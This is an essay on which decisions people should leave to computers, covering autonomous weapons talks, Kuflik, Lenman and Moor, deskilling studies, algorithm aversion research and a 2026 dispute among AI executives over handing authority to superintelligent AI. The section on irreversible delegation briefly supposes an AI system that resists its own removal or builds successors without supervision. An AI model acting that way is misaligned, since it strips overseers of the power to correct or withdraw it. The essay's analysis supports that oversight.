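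In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This rules out a computer that launches them by itself, but it doesn't cover the computers used to detect an attack. In 1983, people had full control of the launch decision, and the danger came from a false computer warning.

### What states have agreed

The United States and China have since gone a little further, though it is unclear how far. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included that agreement. In its own account, China said more generally that AI should stay "always under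 human control". Someone who approves a target every 86 seconds is "involved", so even a written version of Bessent's wording might not change much.

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished three years of work on possible rules. Their report affirmed that complying with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened it, and that the final text dropped references to predictability, reliability and explainability. Supporters of the comparative view should regret this as much as anyone, since an army can't show that a weapon does better than soldiers without showing that it is reliable.

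The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument, and the experts, who will report back in 2028, may still recommend a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

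The ICRC wants binding bans on two kinds of autonomous weapon, and the bans correspond closely to the two views. The first would cover weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, so a manufacturer could in principle avoid it by building a more predictable weapon. The second would cover weapons that target people, however well they perform. Arkin's checkpoint robot might one day be predictable enough to avoid the first ban, but the second would always cover it. Because the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 parties can block either ban in 2028.

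## Which choices should people keep for themselves?

People want to keep control of decisions to kill because a wrong decision ends a life. They may want to keep some much smaller decisions because part of the value of the choice lies in making it themselves.

In *Computers in control* (1999), the philosopher Arthur Kuflik imagined a system called Gift-Perfect that holds information about everyone you love. You type "birthday gift for Mom", and it works out what she would like most, orders it and pays from your account. Kuflik thinks you have missed much of the point even if she is delighted, because a present should show that you have thought about her. Effort alone isn't enough, since a man who works hard to find a present he would enjoy himself has hardly thought about the other person.

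Kuflik's other example is a crossword. A program might finish it faster than you and with fewer mistakes, but that gives you no reason to hand it over, since the point is to solve it yourself.

Kuflik offers these cases as a test for anyone who thinks that only outcomes matter. Someone who holds the comparative view can respond by counting the giver's involvement as part of the outcome, but then the track record has to include it too. A survey of how much people liked their presents would give Gift-Perfect an excellent score without measuring the loss of the giver's involvement.

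### Does it matter who made it?

In *On Becoming Redundant or What Computers Shouldn't Do*, James Lenman (2001) argued more broadly that the value of many goods depends on how they came about and on what people contributed to them. The paper begins with a story in which a computer has composed 24 million hours of music as good as Bach's, and human composers have almost disappeared. Machines go on to replace people in science, conversation and sex. In the year 3000, aliens land and find machines writing symphonies and proving theorems, with nobody there. Weckert (2007) reprinted the paper in *Computer Ethics*, alongside Kuflik's and Moor's.

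Lenman finds conversation an easier case than music. A machine may tell you that it is delighted about your pay rise, but on his view it isn't delighted, so it has fooled you. He also asks us to imagine a piece of music as astonishing as Bach, composed five minutes ago by a machine that can produce a thousand more in a few minutes. He thinks it might move us but wouldn't interest us in the same way. This seems right about a letter from a friend but is less clear for music, because people also love birdsong, which nobody composed for them.

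For some tasks, people may prefer a machine. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick suggest cleaning, waste disposal and personal hygiene, where we sometimes need help but would rather not have another person there.

### A ban or a freedom to decline?

These arguments give little support to a ban. The person who solves a crossword gets most of the value from it, so that person can decide whether to hand it over. Someone who hates choosing presents but wants his mother to have a nice one may be right to use Gift-Perfect. The examples support a freedom to decline, so that nobody has to hand over a choice just because a computer would choose better.

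Lenman's argument about work shows why that freedom may not be enough. He thinks people need to be useful to others as well as to have their own needs met. If machines supply all of a town's bread, a baker is free to go on baking, but nobody needs the loaves. Each customer has made a reasonable choice, but together they have ended the town's need for the baker, who can't restore it by declining to use a machine. Lenman compares this to being the only guest at a dinner party who hasn't brought a dish.

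He considers the objection that a car's buyer has no reason to care whether people or machines built it. He replies that the difference may be tiny for one car, but it adds up over everything a society consumes if some of its members had no part in making any of it. He would prefer that everyone work fewer hours, rather than have a few people do all the work that remains. This argument is about sharing work, and it doesn't identify any particular decision that computers must not make.

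The argument also weakens when other people have to live with the consequences of the choice. A judge may find sentencing meaningful, but the burglar goes to prison, and the judge's fulfilment is a poor reason to give him a worse sentence. Moor made the same point about doctors who enjoy diagnosing patients.

Government is a harder case, because citizens both make the choices and live with the results. They might reasonably prefer running their own country somewhat badly to having a computer run it well, just as someone might prefer solving a crossword with a few mistakes to being given the answers. But a majority that votes for bad laws also imposes them on the people who voted against them.

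### Losing the skill to take a decision back

You can give up crosswords and start again tomorrow, but some decisions are harder to take back from a computer, because people lose the skill without practice and need much the same skill to notice the computer's mistakes.

Kuflik warned that people who rely heavily on programs may lose touch with the experience and insight that went into designing them. He quotes the engineer Henry Petroski on structural design. Engineers who calculated stresses by hand didn't have time to analyse everything, so they generally made structures stronger than necessary. Software can trim every part to the minimum. If the engineer enters an incorrect description of the structure, there is less spare strength to make up for the mistake, and an engineer with no feel for the structure is unlikely to suspect the numbers.

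The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

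But the doctors may not have lost any skill. The centres did 1,382 examinations after the change, with and without AI, up from 795 before it, so the doctors may have been more rushed or the extra patients healthier. In the examinations with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of cases, also below the 28.4% from before the system arrived. The patients or the workload had probably changed too, unless the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it. A better study would choose at random which doctors got the AI, let them use it for a year, and then have everyone work without it.

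Research on pilots suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots mostly still handled the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. The trouble with recognising failures is worrying because that skill is a large part of overseeing an automatic system.

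People who rely on a computer from the start may never learn the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which some of nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students practised mathematics with a chatbot. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on an exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm.

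In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) argues that an institution can lose something important even if the computer never makes a mistake and a few specialists keep their skills. In one of Yao's examples, a public agency sends an applicant a correct decision, but nobody the applicant can reach can explain why the rule is the way it is. Yao calls this kind of loss "capacity dissolution". It is hard to notice because the early signs look like improvement. Reports are better written, decisions arrive sooner, and each success removes a chance for someone to practise judging whether the system is doing the right thing.

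John Danaher goes further in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, predicting that automation will make people less able and less willing to act as responsible moral agents. Yao's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements, and a fall in adenoma detection at four clinics is very weak evidence for a change in people's whole moral character. Losing a skill is also often harmless. For example, few people can use logarithm tables now, but this rarely matters because the tables are hardly ever needed.

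Where a skill matters, an institution can preserve it by leaving some cases to people, but if the computer is better, people will make more mistakes in those cases. Suppose doctors working alone miss adenomas in 6 more of every 100 patients than doctors with AI. A hospital that does a tenth of its examinations without AI will then miss them in 6 more of every 1,000 patients than if it always used AI. It could avoid most of these extra misses by having doctors practise on recordings of old cases where the correct answers are known. A bail court can't do this as easily, because it doesn't know what the defendants it jailed would have done if released.

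### The one decision Moor reserved for people

Moor rejected every general rule he considered for keeping decisions away from computers, except that they should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them. We judge other decisions by whether they serve our goals, but Moor argued that, by definition, we have no further goals by which to judge the basic ones. A computer therefore couldn't build up a record of choosing basic goals well, because anyone judging its choices would have to assume the goals in question.

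People have no track record of choosing basic goals correctly either, so Moor's reason for keeping this decision with them can't be that they are better at it. He gave another reason almost in passing, which is that we want computers to work for our ends. If a computer decided to promote the welfare of computers at the expense of people (one of his examples), it would no longer be working for us, however well it pursued its new goal. So the exception depends on who has the authority to choose, which is usually what matters to people who hold the categorical view.

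Moor thought the ban would rule out very little, since basic goals stay fairly constant and people rarely decide to change them. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson doubts that anyone can enforce it. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), she argues that people can't keep computers from choosing values, because values are intertwined with the decisions computers make.

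This can happen in cancer screening. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer. A computer program scores each scan, and the hospital calls back everyone whose scan scores above a threshold.

| Threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 297 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 792 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 1,485 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium finds 10 more cancers and causes 495 more false alarms, or about 50 for each extra cancer. Lowering it again to low finds only 5 more cancers and causes 693 more false alarms, or about 139 for each. Someone who thinks missing a cancer is as bad as 100 false alarms should choose the medium threshold, while someone who thinks it is as bad as 200 should choose the low one. As with the errors of judges and bail programs, the hospital won't learn from a longer record which of them is right.

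This looks like a decision about priorities, so on Moor's view people should make it. But suppose the hospital just asks for the most accurate program, meaning the one with the fewest errors. A program that calls nobody back would make fewer errors than any of the three thresholds. It would miss all 100 cancers in 10,000 cases and still be 99% accurate. Asking for the fewest errors treats a missed cancer as no worse than an unnecessary second scan. The hospital would have set that priority without knowingly choosing it or asking the computer to choose it.

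Moor could reply that a committee should have set the trade-off. A committee could certainly have set a single threshold, but the right trade-off may depend on the patient's age, how fast the tumour is likely to grow and how dangerous the follow-up tests are, and no committee can discuss every combination. The program has to extend the committee's priorities to cases the committee never considered, and will settle some small questions of value as it does. Officials do the same when they apply a law to a situation the legislature didn't foresee.

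Johnson's objection therefore seems right if Moor's ban is meant to determine which decisions computers may make. The objection is weaker if the ban is about who has the last word, because people can work out what trade-off a program is making, as in the table, and change it if they disagree. In screening, a hospital could let each patient choose a threshold, since the patient bears most of the harm from either kind of error.

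### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies argued in public about a far larger delegation. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Madison Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported a clash over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Axios described a consensus among some Anthropic employees associated with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, they believed that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. An Anthropic spokesperson disputed this account and said the company trains its model, Claude, to preserve human control.

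Two rivals had already spoken against such a handover without naming Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said earlier that month that losing all control over the future in exchange for curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch". On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

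Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a reply that NDTV Profit reproduces in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but thinks that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination in exchange. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He takes the categorical view on this question, because better results wouldn't change his mind.

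He gave a different answer about specific tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. For these, he weighed the benefits, including many lives saved, against harms such as lost jobs. He also said, much as Kuflik did, that people will sometimes prefer to do things themselves even if AI can do them better.

Amanda Castro (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that the two questions are becoming harder to separate. Suppose a government uses AI to forecast the economy, draft the budget, assess benefit claims and recommend changes to the law. Each of these is a task, and ministers still sign everything. But if they can't follow the forecasts and have no other draft to compare, they may have very little left to decide. This is the difficulty Johnson found in Moor's ban, but on the scale of a whole country.

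Moor was more open than Amodei to letting computers make the major decisions about running society. In 1979 he wrote that they might one day make these decisions better than people do, and that human life might be substantially better as a result. He could accept this as long as people chose the goals and kept asking whether computers should still be making the decisions. Amodei would refuse even then, because he thinks the public's right to govern itself doesn't depend on governing well.

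On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, announced that Britain would seek an agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. Its effect would depend on what "control" means. Requiring a person to approve every decision would ban driverless taxis, but Waymo's cars already meet a requirement that people be able to withdraw a system that is doing badly.

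None of these men publicly argued for a handover, so much of the quarrel was about who secretly favoured one. The Straits Times noted that Amodei's reply didn't address some of his earlier remarks, including a 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order people around, though predicting this is not the same as recommending it. Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling products much like Anthropic's. He has a commercial interest in making that accusation, as his rivals do in suggesting that his company is different.

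The employees' reported view deserves more consideration than it got. If a superintelligent system could prevent wars and cure diseases that people can't, then keeping people in charge would cause avoidable deaths, just as keeping soldiers at Arkin's checkpoint might. But it is hard to see what track record could justify putting such a system in charge. Good decisions about cars and drugs are weak evidence of how a system would govern a country. A small trial would be better evidence, but it could not show what the system would do once nobody could stop it.

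### When nobody can reverse the delegation

A court that regrets letting a program decide bail can usually return those decisions to its judges. Kuflik thinks responsible people must always keep this kind of power, which he calls background oversight. They must stay alert to obvious signs of trouble, review the system from time to time, and withdraw its authority if it no longer does what they authorised it to do, but they don't have to check every decision. He distinguishes this from the power to override a single decision, which he accepts may sometimes do more harm than good.

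Kuflik compares background oversight to seeing a good doctor. You follow the doctor's advice without checking all of it, but you leave if the doctor is drunk or prescribes something bizarre, which you can recognise without medical training. He would object as strongly to giving a person irrevocable authority as to giving it to a computer. But his example works best for obvious failures, and a superintelligent system might go wrong in ways that look sensible to everyone it governs.

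Someone who cares only about results also has reason to avoid an irreversible delegation. Suppose a country is 95% sure that a system would govern it better than people do, producing 10 extra units of benefit a year. There is a 5% chance that the system would instead do 300 units of harm a year. If people would notice the harm and remove the system after one bad year, the expected result over 50 years is:

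0.95 × 10 × 50 − 0.05 × 300 × 1 = 475 − 15 = 460

If they can't remove it, the harm continues for all 50 years:

0.95 × 10 × 50 − 0.05 × 300 × 50 = 475 − 750 = −275

These numbers are invented, but they show that evidence strong enough to justify a delegation people can reverse can be far too weak to justify a permanent one. The country would have to be more than about 96.8% sure of the system before permanent delegation did more good than harm on average.

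Keeping the power to reverse a delegation is risky too. People who too often overrule good programs might also switch off a good system in a panic, and some people might die while it was off. But they could switch it back on, whereas they couldn't undo a permanent handover to a bad system.

A delegation can become irreversible without anyone intending it. A government may keep the legal power to dismiss a system but lose the ability to replace it, because the people who used to do the work have retired and nobody has trained successors. Yao similarly argues that an individual's right to opt out means little if using it leads to long delays or worse service. A system that could resist its own removal would make the legal power worthless even if trained people were ready to take over.

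Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is weakest for writing software, which he gives as an example of an ordinary task but which is also how an AI system could build its successors. He acknowledged that this might make AI improve faster than people can control, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding. The Straits Times pointed out that he didn't say where the limit should be. According to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September, and each new version speeds up work on the next.

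Kuflik ended his paper by imagining machines that always do what is just and kind. He wondered whether people should obey them or step aside, and tentatively rejected both. He suggested that a decent person's role may simply be to live honestly, justly and kindly and to encourage others to do the same. Someone whose child such a machine could have saved might find this a poor reason to refuse its help. But people could accept its help without giving it permanent authority. Permanent authority would also bind everyone born later. Constitutions bind people who never voted for them too, but most include a procedure for changing them.

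## Who accepts decisions made by computers, and who refuses them?

When Sam Altman called handing over the future "a terrible sales pitch", he was partly predicting what the public would accept. Nobody can test that prediction directly, but psychologists have offered people computer decisions about smaller matters and counted how many refused them. The results vary so much that researchers have names for two opposite reactions, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation.

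### Watching the computer make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to act as admissions officers. In the first of their five studies, 361 people predicted how well real business students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first practised on 15 students and learned how far off they had been. Others watched the model make 15 predictions, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, at a dollar for each close prediction.

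People's errors in the admissions task were 15% to 29% larger than the model's. Yet participants who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat them. Seeing their own larger errors didn't make them similarly less willing to bet on themselves. The researchers found the same pattern when people ranked American states by airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and confirmed it with 1,036 new participants.

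Most people who had watched the model didn't think they were better than it. On average they were about equally confident in both, but people who were equally confident usually bet on the human. They seem to have wanted the model to be clearly better before they gave up their own judgement.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. The model was better than people but still not good. It missed a student's rank by about 22 places in 100 on average, and someone who had read that it was "sophisticated" may have expected more. People also had little money at stake. In the first study, the model's predictions would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Someone who gives up 40 cents to rely on their own judgement might not do so if it lowered their chance of surviving an operation.

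### Taking the computer's advice

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found nearly the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them the answer was probably 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. Half the participants read that the advice came from other people, and half that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses.

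The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, while the others moved 30%. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds and was then advised 163 would move to 152 at the first rate and 149 at the second.

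People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when they predicted the chart positions of pop songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how much a stranger would enjoy a date (0.38 against 0.26). When Logg and colleagues showed the dating experiment to 119 researchers, many of them specialists in human judgement, the researchers on average predicted that people would prefer human advice.

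The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's participants also tended to choose the model if they had not yet seen it perform. Logg's own participants never saw the algorithm make a mistake. The alternatives also differed, since Dietvorst's participants mostly chose between the model and themselves, while Logg's mostly compared an algorithm with other people. When Logg and colleagues let people choose between an algorithm and their own judgement, the preference for the algorithm weakened. But overconfidence in their own judgement can't fully explain why people reject algorithms, because Dietvorst and colleagues found that watching the model made people less likely to choose it even when the alternative was a stranger's predictions.

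In the bail court, the judge is like Dietvorst's participants, because she compares the program with her own judgement and has probably seen some of its mistakes. The defendant is closer to Logg's participants, because he compares the program with a stranger and hasn't seen the record of either. Judges may therefore be less willing than defendants to accept the program. Logg and colleagues also found that 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts for a living, gave an algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, and that this made their forecasts less accurate.

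### Moral decisions and medical ones

Unlike guessing a weight, moral decisions can harm people and may not have a right answer. In nine studies published in 2018, the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray asked people about machines that make such decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People objected to them, largely because they thought a machine can't fully think or feel. This is close to Weizenbaum's reason for keeping computers out of court. People still objected when the decision turned out well. They objected less when the researchers limited the machine to giving advice or described it as more expert, but the objection was hard to eliminate.

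The studies show that one good outcome in a story doesn't remove the objection, but they are weaker evidence about what a track record of 10,000 successes would do. A reader who learns that one decision by a machine saved lives may still reasonably think that the machine was lucky, or that its next decision will go badly.

In medicine, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge reported in 2019 that people avoid computers partly because they see themselves as special cases. When the researchers offered students a free stress assessment, about 40% signed up if a doctor would make the diagnosis and 26% if a computer would, although the students were told that both had the same record of accuracy. People who considered themselves more unusual were more resistant. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the computer's care as personalised, when the patient was someone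 else, or when the computer only supported a doctor.

A hospital could test whether a program overlooks what is unusual about a patient by comparing the program's errors with doctors' errors on patients who have rare combinations of illnesses. But the result won't reassure a patient who thinks no such comparison could include anyone quite like them.

People judge a computer's work more harshly than a person's, even when the two are identical. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023) showed this in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, with risk assessments of the kind that banks, hospitals and police use. The difference in judgment must therefore have come from whether an assessment was labelled as a computer's or a person's.

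*A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) suggests what the label may bring to mind. In late 2019, the researchers held three-hour workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States on AI in job screening, credit scoring, stroke diagnosis and law enforcement. Participants thought AI would apply fixed criteria well but would be largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They wanted decisions to be negotiable, so that someone with an unusual case could get an official to look beyond the formal criteria. Workshops with 60 people can't show how common this wish is, and the participants had in mind the systems they imagined in 2019, which could not respond to an argument as a language model can.

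### How the findings fit together

The most useful attempt to reconcile the experiments is *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which pools 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they think both that it is more capable than a person and that the decision doesn't need to be tailored to an individual. Otherwise, they prefer the person.

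Consistent with this, people favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held and favoured humans by 0.50 otherwise. Neither preference was close to unanimous. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time when both conditions held, and lower about 64% of the time otherwise.

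The theory explains most of the results so far. Predicting song charts requires no knowledge of the person asking, while a diagnosis seems to require a great deal. The theory may also explain the dating experiment, an apparent exception, because participants were predicting what a stranger would like, and Longoni's patients also stopped minding the computer when it was treating someone else. But the theory covers only what people believe about a computer's ability, not how readily evidence changes that belief.

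Another meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), covers 440 results from 76,142 people and finds a slight aversion to AI overall, of 0.21 standard deviations. It also concludes that this aversion is changing fast and often results from how researchers study it. An average over two decades is therefore weak evidence about people who now use a language model every day.

Results also depend on whether researchers ask for opinions or measure behaviour. Qin and colleagues found AI more popular in measures of attitude than of behaviour. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. Those who had to decide strongly preferred human advice. A survey in which most people approve of AI diagnosis could therefore overestimate how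 many would rely on it when ill.

People are also sometimes more willing to use algorithms than their opinions suggest. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps, and few of them would describe this as letting an algorithm make their decisions. They use it because it works and because they can easily ignore its directions.

### Deciding or only checking

People are more willing to accept a machine that enforces rules than one that makes them. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, described a shoe company that wanted to keep its factories ethical but could make more money by cutting corners. Some participants read that an AI checked whether the company followed its ethical rules, and others read that an executive did. Those who read about the AI were slightly more willing to buy the shoes (4.88 against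 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The difference was larger in a similar experiment about a bank (5.24 against 4.21), partly because participants were less inclined to suspect the AI of ulterior motives.

In another of the five studies, some participants read that the checker, whether human or AI, had previously put profit before ethics. They trusted both less, but still suspected the human more. They may have overlooked that the company that chose the AI has a financial interest, even though the program itself has no bonus to protect.

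The last study compared the two roles directly by asking 302 Americans whether an AI or a person would produce more ethical results in a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (the person) to 100 (the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. Nyilasy and colleagues rightly present the difference as support for AI in the first role, but even there the average slightly favored the person. AI looked more popular in the earlier experiments, where participants didn't compare it side by side with a person.

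People also accept an algorithm more readily if they keep some control over it. In three studies, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A hospital or court with a very accurate program may persuade staff to use it by letting them change its decisions, but the experiments on human vetoes suggest that these changes may make the results worse. Allowing only small changes could be a good compromise, since it limits the damage and seems to satisfy people.

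### Who differs from whom?

Attitudes toward AI differ widely between countries. In a 25-country Pew Research Center survey published in October 2025, about half of adults in the United States and Italy said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. These answers reflect general feelings about AI, including worries about jobs and fake videos, so someone could be very concerned about AI and still want it to read their X-ray.

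Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries with more education and internet use. This doesn't show that educated people are more averse, because within a country they may be less averse than their neighbours. In Logg's weight experiment, participants who were better with numbers relied more on the algorithm's advice, though the correlation was weak (0.21). Age made no difference there, but half of the participants were 28 or younger, so the experiment provides little evidence about pensioners.

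*In Praise of Computation* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) found people about equally divided when they simply had to choose between a person and an algorithm. In an earlier version, whose abstract appears on The Living Library, the only persistent demographic difference was that men liked algorithms more than women did.

Experience can raise or lower people's trust in computers. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence in a model after watching it perform. In Nyilasy's last study, people who already liked AI were more willing to trust it with ethics (a correlation of 0.41). Neither result shows how years of using AI affect someone's willingness to let it decide, because people who like AI probably also choose to use it more.

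People's opinion of the human alternative may matter more than any of these traits. Bigman and colleagues reported in 2021, from four studies in the United States and Singapore, that drawing attention to racial and economic inequality in medical outcomes made people more willing to let an algorithm decide which patients to treat first. That would make sense if they thought doctors were partly to blame. A defendant who believes local judges are prejudiced may want the bail program for the same reason, even if he has no particular faith in computers.

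In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), 15 people in Singapore, all over 40, trained a language model to speak for them if they became too ill to decide about resuscitation. Six of them could not name anyone they would trust to do this. Across five imagined illnesses, participants agreed with the model's choices 86.7% of the time. The paper cites research showing that human proxies get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases, but the comparison is not fair because the participants were judging hypothetical cases soon after stating their preferences. Some participants wanted the model only to help them think, while others would have let it act for them if a person approved its decision.

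### How much refusal remains when the computer does better?

*Worse Than Human?* (Bambauer and Risch, 2022) comes closest to testing this for everyday decisions. Each of its 3,971 American respondents imagined one of four situations: a coffee shop's prize draw, a bank loan, a disputed traffic fine, or a place in a trial of a promising treatment. The survey randomly assigned the decision to a person or an algorithm, gave some facts about both, and let the respondent switch to the other.

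When the error rates were unknown and the person and the algorithm were equally fast and cheap, 65% of respondents chose the person. That share was 60% when both had low error rates and 64% when both had high ones. But respondents readily dropped this preference if the algorithm was faster, cheaper or more accurate. Cost influenced them even more than accuracy did. In the traffic case, for example, some respondents read that they would pay $200 if the algorithm found against them and $300 if a judge did. Higher stakes made people slightly more likely to prefer a human, but the stakes mattered less than which decision maker the survey had first assigned them.

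Overall, 52.2% of survey respondents chose the algorithm over a person, according to the University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions*. The algorithm was never slower or more expensive than the person in any version of the survey, so the result doesn't show that a small majority prefers algorithms in general. The survey also left out criminal sentencing, and Bambauer and Risch say their conclusions don't extend to it.

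Other people are harder to persuade. When Sunstein and Reisch briefly described the data that an algorithm used, many participants switched to it, even if they had also read about the human's experience. But at least a third kept the same preference whatever they read. That third includes both firm supporters and firm opponents of algorithms, so the share who always refuse must be smaller. Participants learned only what data the algorithm used, not how well it performed, and a good record might have persuaded more of them.

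Patients seem to refuse medical decisions by computers even when there is good evidence that the computers do better. Woods's *Robophobia* cites research in which patients preferred a human provider after learning that the human was less effective. MIT Sloan's account of the work by Qin and colleagues gives the example of skin cancer, where patients often prefer a doctor even if an AI system identifies the disease more accurately.

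*Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pools 32 experiments that tried various ways of reducing aversion and finds an average improvement of 0.23 standard deviations. That is about as large as the average aversion in *Not all AI is created equal*, but less than half of the 0.50 that Qin and colleagues found for decisions that people think computers make badly or that people want tailored to them. The experiments differ too much to subtract one figure from another, but the figures suggest that these methods can largely overcome mild aversion, though not strong aversion.

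The share of people who still refuse decisions made by computers varies with the kind of decision. Most people seem willing to accept a plainly better computer for routine decisions, but a substantial number still refuse computers for medical and moral ones. Almost nobody has tested how those who refuse would respond to a long and convincing record.

How people learn about the record probably also matters. Suppose a bail program makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 cases a year and judges would have made 1,500. An annual report would show 500 fewer errors, but a local newspaper that covered each error would run nearly three stories a day. Bambauer and Risch's respondents saw something like the annual report, while Dietvorst's participants saw something more like the newspaper coverage. A court that publishes every mistake for openness may lose support for a program that makes fewer errors than its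 judges.

### Is refusal a mistake?

Woods, a law professor, calls the bias against machines "robophobia" and argues that it is dangerous because it makes people choose worse decision makers. He thinks the main question is whether a machine outperforms the current method, not whether it has flaws. He says we tolerate enormous risks from one another but almost none from machines. In 2018, for example, Arizona's governor shut down Uber's tests of self-driving cars after one of them killed a pedestrian. Human drivers killed 1,010 people on the state's roads that year, and the governor announced no special policy in response.

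Woods's argument compares self-driving cars with human drivers, so it needs the death rate for each. A small test fleet that drove as safely as people would probably not have killed anyone. The one death could have been bad luck, but it was a reason to suspect that the cars were more dangerous than people, so stopping the tests was not obviously irrational. The argument is much stronger for a system with a record like Waymo's, which the public could not have seen in 2018.

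Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) argue in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that whether refusing an algorithm is a mistake depends on whether it does better than people. If the algorithm generally does better, preferring a person appears to be a serious mistake, although there may be a good reason for it in a particular case. If nobody knows which does better, preferring a person may or may not be a mistake. If people do better, it isn't one. Many institutions don't know which does better, for the same reasons that bail records are so hard to interpret.

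They also list several causes of aversion, and these deserve different responses:

- **Wanting to decide for oneself.** This can be perfectly reasonable, as with Kuflik's crossword, and evidence about accuracy doesn't address it.
- **A moral or emotional objection.** This may express a belief about what a court owes a defendant, which better predictions would not refute, or it may be mere discomfort.
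- **Believing that experts know something the algorithm doesn't.** This is sometimes true, and researchers can often test it.
- **Not knowing why algorithms do well.** Information can help with this, as it seems to have done for many of Sunstein and Reisch's participants.
- **Forgiving people's errors more easily than a computer's.** Dietvorst's participants did this, and it cost them money.
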